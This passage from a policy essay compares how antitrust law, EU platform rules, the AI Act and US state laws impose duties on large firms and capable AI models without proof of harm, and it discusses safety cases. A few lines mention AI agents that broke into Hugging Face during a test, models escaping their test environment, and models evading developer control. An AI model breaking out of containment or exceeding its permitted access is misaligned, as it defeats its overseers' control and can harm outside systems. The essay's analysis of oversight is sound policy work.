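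Hand still made an exception for a company that becomes a monopoly through skill, or because the market has room for only one plant. Alcoa didn't qualify, because it had kept adding capacity before competitors could enter, and its output grew almost eightfold between 1912 and 1934. So Hand did require some conduct beyond size, though most people would have called it healthy ambition in a smaller company.

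The Supreme Court later settled on a rule closer to the one in the steel case. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), Justice Scalia wrote that merely having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful, and useful, because the hope of high profits encourages companies to take risks and innovate. A plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct as well as monopoly power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*, the government's antitrust agencies likewise treat monopoly status as relevant only in connection with a company's conduct.

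Even in the case that most firmly declares monopoly lawful, the monopolist already had duties that smaller companies lacked. Verizon owned the established local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law required companies in that position to share their networks with rivals, whether or not they had misbehaved. When rivals complained that their orders were going unfilled, regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to its competitors. Scalia regarded this supervision as a reason for antitrust courts to do less.

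### Special responsibility in Europe

The EU's treaties forbid companies to abuse a dominant position, but not to hold one. In 1983 the European Court of Justice ruled on discounts that the tyre company Michelin gave to Dutch dealers. It said that calling a company dominant is not a criticism, but that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct damage genuine competition.

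So the same act can be lawful for one company and unlawful for another. If a small brewery offers pubs a discount for selling only its beer, other breweries can still supply other pubs. If the brewery that already supplies most pubs makes the same offer, its rivals may have nobody left to sell to. The European Commission, which enforces the rule, has to prove that the company is dominant and that its conduct could restrict competition. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant harm or that drinkers have already paid more.

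European courts define dominance as the power to behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors, customers and consumers. This definition is closer to the narrower worry, about power that other people can't correct, than to the worry about reach. By this test, the maker of Daraprim could be dominant while a large supermarket chain might not be.

### Platforms with 45 million users

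The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 relies on reach much more directly. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, these services must assess whether they contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, interference in elections and damage to children's health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and give researchers access to data.

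The Commission doesn't have to show that a platform has caused any of these harms or is likely to. Wikipedia is on the list, although a charity runs it without selling advertising. A forum whose 50,000 members plan violence would not be, though the Act's basic rules on illegal content would still apply to it. Amazon went to court to argue that an online shop doesn't pose such risks. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in November 2025, holding that lawmakers could reasonably believe that marketplaces of that size do pose them. A company can therefore dispute its user count but not the presumption that so many users create a risk.

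Regulators can also fine a company without proving that it harmed its users. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it kept an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructed researchers, which made it harder for outsiders to look for harm.

The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, is stricter. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, for three years, it has met two tests:

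- It has had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or in the last year an average market value of at least €75 billion, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

A company can rebut this presumption in exceptional cases. Gmail passed the thresholds, but the Commission accepted Google's argument that the service was not an important gateway for businesses.

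Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above those of competitors or combine people's personal data from different services without consent. The Commission does not have to prove that a breach reduced competition. Fines can be large, and in July 2026 *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission had announced one of €890 million against Google.

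Lawmakers chose many of the Act's prohibitions after watching what large companies did, so those prohibitions are not based on reach alone. The Commission began investigating Google in 2010 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, fined it €2.4 billion in 2017, and won the final appeal only in 2024. Lawmakers had evidence about the practice, and they used size to decide which companies to ban from it without another fourteen-year case. Someone who wants to do the same for AI needs a list of practices that have gone wrong.

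### Reach and computing power in the AI Act

Among AI laws, the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to the general premise. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers risks that are specific to highly capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to their reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, similarly treats a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant effect on the market.

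In practice, the Act measures something else first. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers usually estimate this number as

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024 with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, only a third of the threshold. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Computing power is a rough guide to what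 a model can do and no guide to how many people use it.

The Commission can fill this gap by designating a model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria it must consider, starting with the model's parameters, data and training computation. Later criteria include the number of registered users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market. The Commission presumes high impact once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It must also update the thresholds as technology changes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the computation-based presumption only by showing what its model can and can't do.

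The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Reach and computing power determine which developers must look for these dangers, but the list itself depends on the kind of risk-specific argument that the five steps were supposed to make unnecessary.

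The European Commission's AI Office began enforcement in late August 2026 by sending its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

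Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called for the EU to be able to check those declarations. Self-reporting is a serious weakness in any rule that relies on it, because a company that has missed a danger, or wants to hide one, will file a reassuring report.

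### American state laws

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both set a higher computing threshold than the EU's, so the Llama model mentioned earlier would not reach it.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | What the authorities need not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | That the model has done harm |
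| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | That the model is dangerous |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar thresholds for computation and revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | That the model is dangerous |

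The revenue threshold has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and still avoid the strictest requirements of California's law. Lawmakers included the threshold mainly to spare small companies paperwork. That is sensible for most products but odd for AI models, because their worst effects don't depend on sales.

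California's law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain causes, such as help with making biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. Companies have to explain publicly how they deal with these risks, but the state doesn't license their models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

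### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case puts a heavier burden on the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. British law soon required this, and an operator can't run an installation until the regulator accepts its case.

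A safety case begins with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A developer might claim that a model won't damage outside computers during training. It could argue that the model isn't good enough at hacking, can't get out of its test environment, or wouldn't try. Tests of the model's skills would support the first argument, and repeated failed attempts to escape would support the second. The regulator can object by pointing to a gap in the argument, without having to say what will go wrong.

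Requiring a safety case is the closest that ordinary regulation comes to the burden premise, but it still depends on arguments about specific risks, which the developer must supply. If nobody thinks of a particular danger, the safety case won't address it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the engineers had missed the danger partly because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe.

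In September 2026, after pausing training on its most capable models, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing frontier training runs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this would be enough but thought it far better than current practice. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before releasing a research model to staff and again before releasing it to the public. It also said that it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out.

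OpenAI's own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Unlike an oil company, which has to convince a regulator who gains nothing from the oil, OpenAI has to convince people within its own organization. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

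For dangers that arise during training, capability is a better trigger for regulation than reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, not serving the public, so a threshold of 45 million users would not have applied to them.

### A graded presumption and its exceptions

Most of these rules fit a graded presumption. If a company has great reach, or a model is highly capable, the authorities can require the company or the model's developer to run tests, answer questions and file reports without proving harm. To punish or forbid something, they usually have to prove misconduct or identify a harmful practice.

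The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that an EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban applies regardless of how many users a system has, because the harm is already clear. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta whether they had assessed the risk of such apps spreading through their services. It could question these companies because of their reach, without accusing them of making the images.

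The pattern supports light precautions against powerful technologies, but it is poor evidence for the general premise, because lawmakers would have reason to start with large platforms even if small ones were more dangerous. Suppose an audit costs €1 million. That is about two cents per user for a platform with 45 million users and €22 per user for one with 45,000. In the threshold calculation, the cost of the audit stays the same while the possible loss grows with the number of users. The audit can therefore be worthwhile only for the large platform, even if each user of the small one faces a greater risk.

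Laws also depend on whom they would affect. Most gatekeepers are American, so European voters lose little when the EU restricts them, and President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. American legislators have reason to be lenient with companies that pay taxes and employ people in their states. Many governments have chosen graded rules, which shows that such rules are workable and popular enough to pass, but not that they strike the right balance.

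Some laws restrict size itself. In 2004 the US Congress barred any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of American households. The government doesn't have to show that an owner would slant the news. The limit makes sense given how easily Hitler took over German radio, and it resembles the separation of powers more than a penalty. Merger law also acts early. American companies must tell the government about large mergers and wait before completing them, and a court can block a merger that may substantially reduce competition. The government could have challenged the steel combination before it formed if this law had existed in 1901.

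Banking regulators require the world's most important banks to hold extra capital, and they set the amount partly by size. They don't have to predict which loans will fail, but they know how the harm would spread, because the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 showed how one bank's losses can endanger others.

The strictest ordinary rules are those for medicines, and they apply regardless of reach. A company needs approval to sell a drug to 200 patients with a rare disease, while a social network can sign up 200 million people without any approval. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. She didn't yet know that it caused birth defects. Doctors discovered this only in late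 1961, after thousands of babies in other countries had been born with damaged limbs.

This is the best case for making a developer prove safety before anyone has identified the harm. Kelsey was right to refuse, even though her main specific worry was nerve damage. But she could draw on long experience of drugs with hidden side effects, and she knew which tests could reveal them. Her decision didn't depend on how many people would take this drug.
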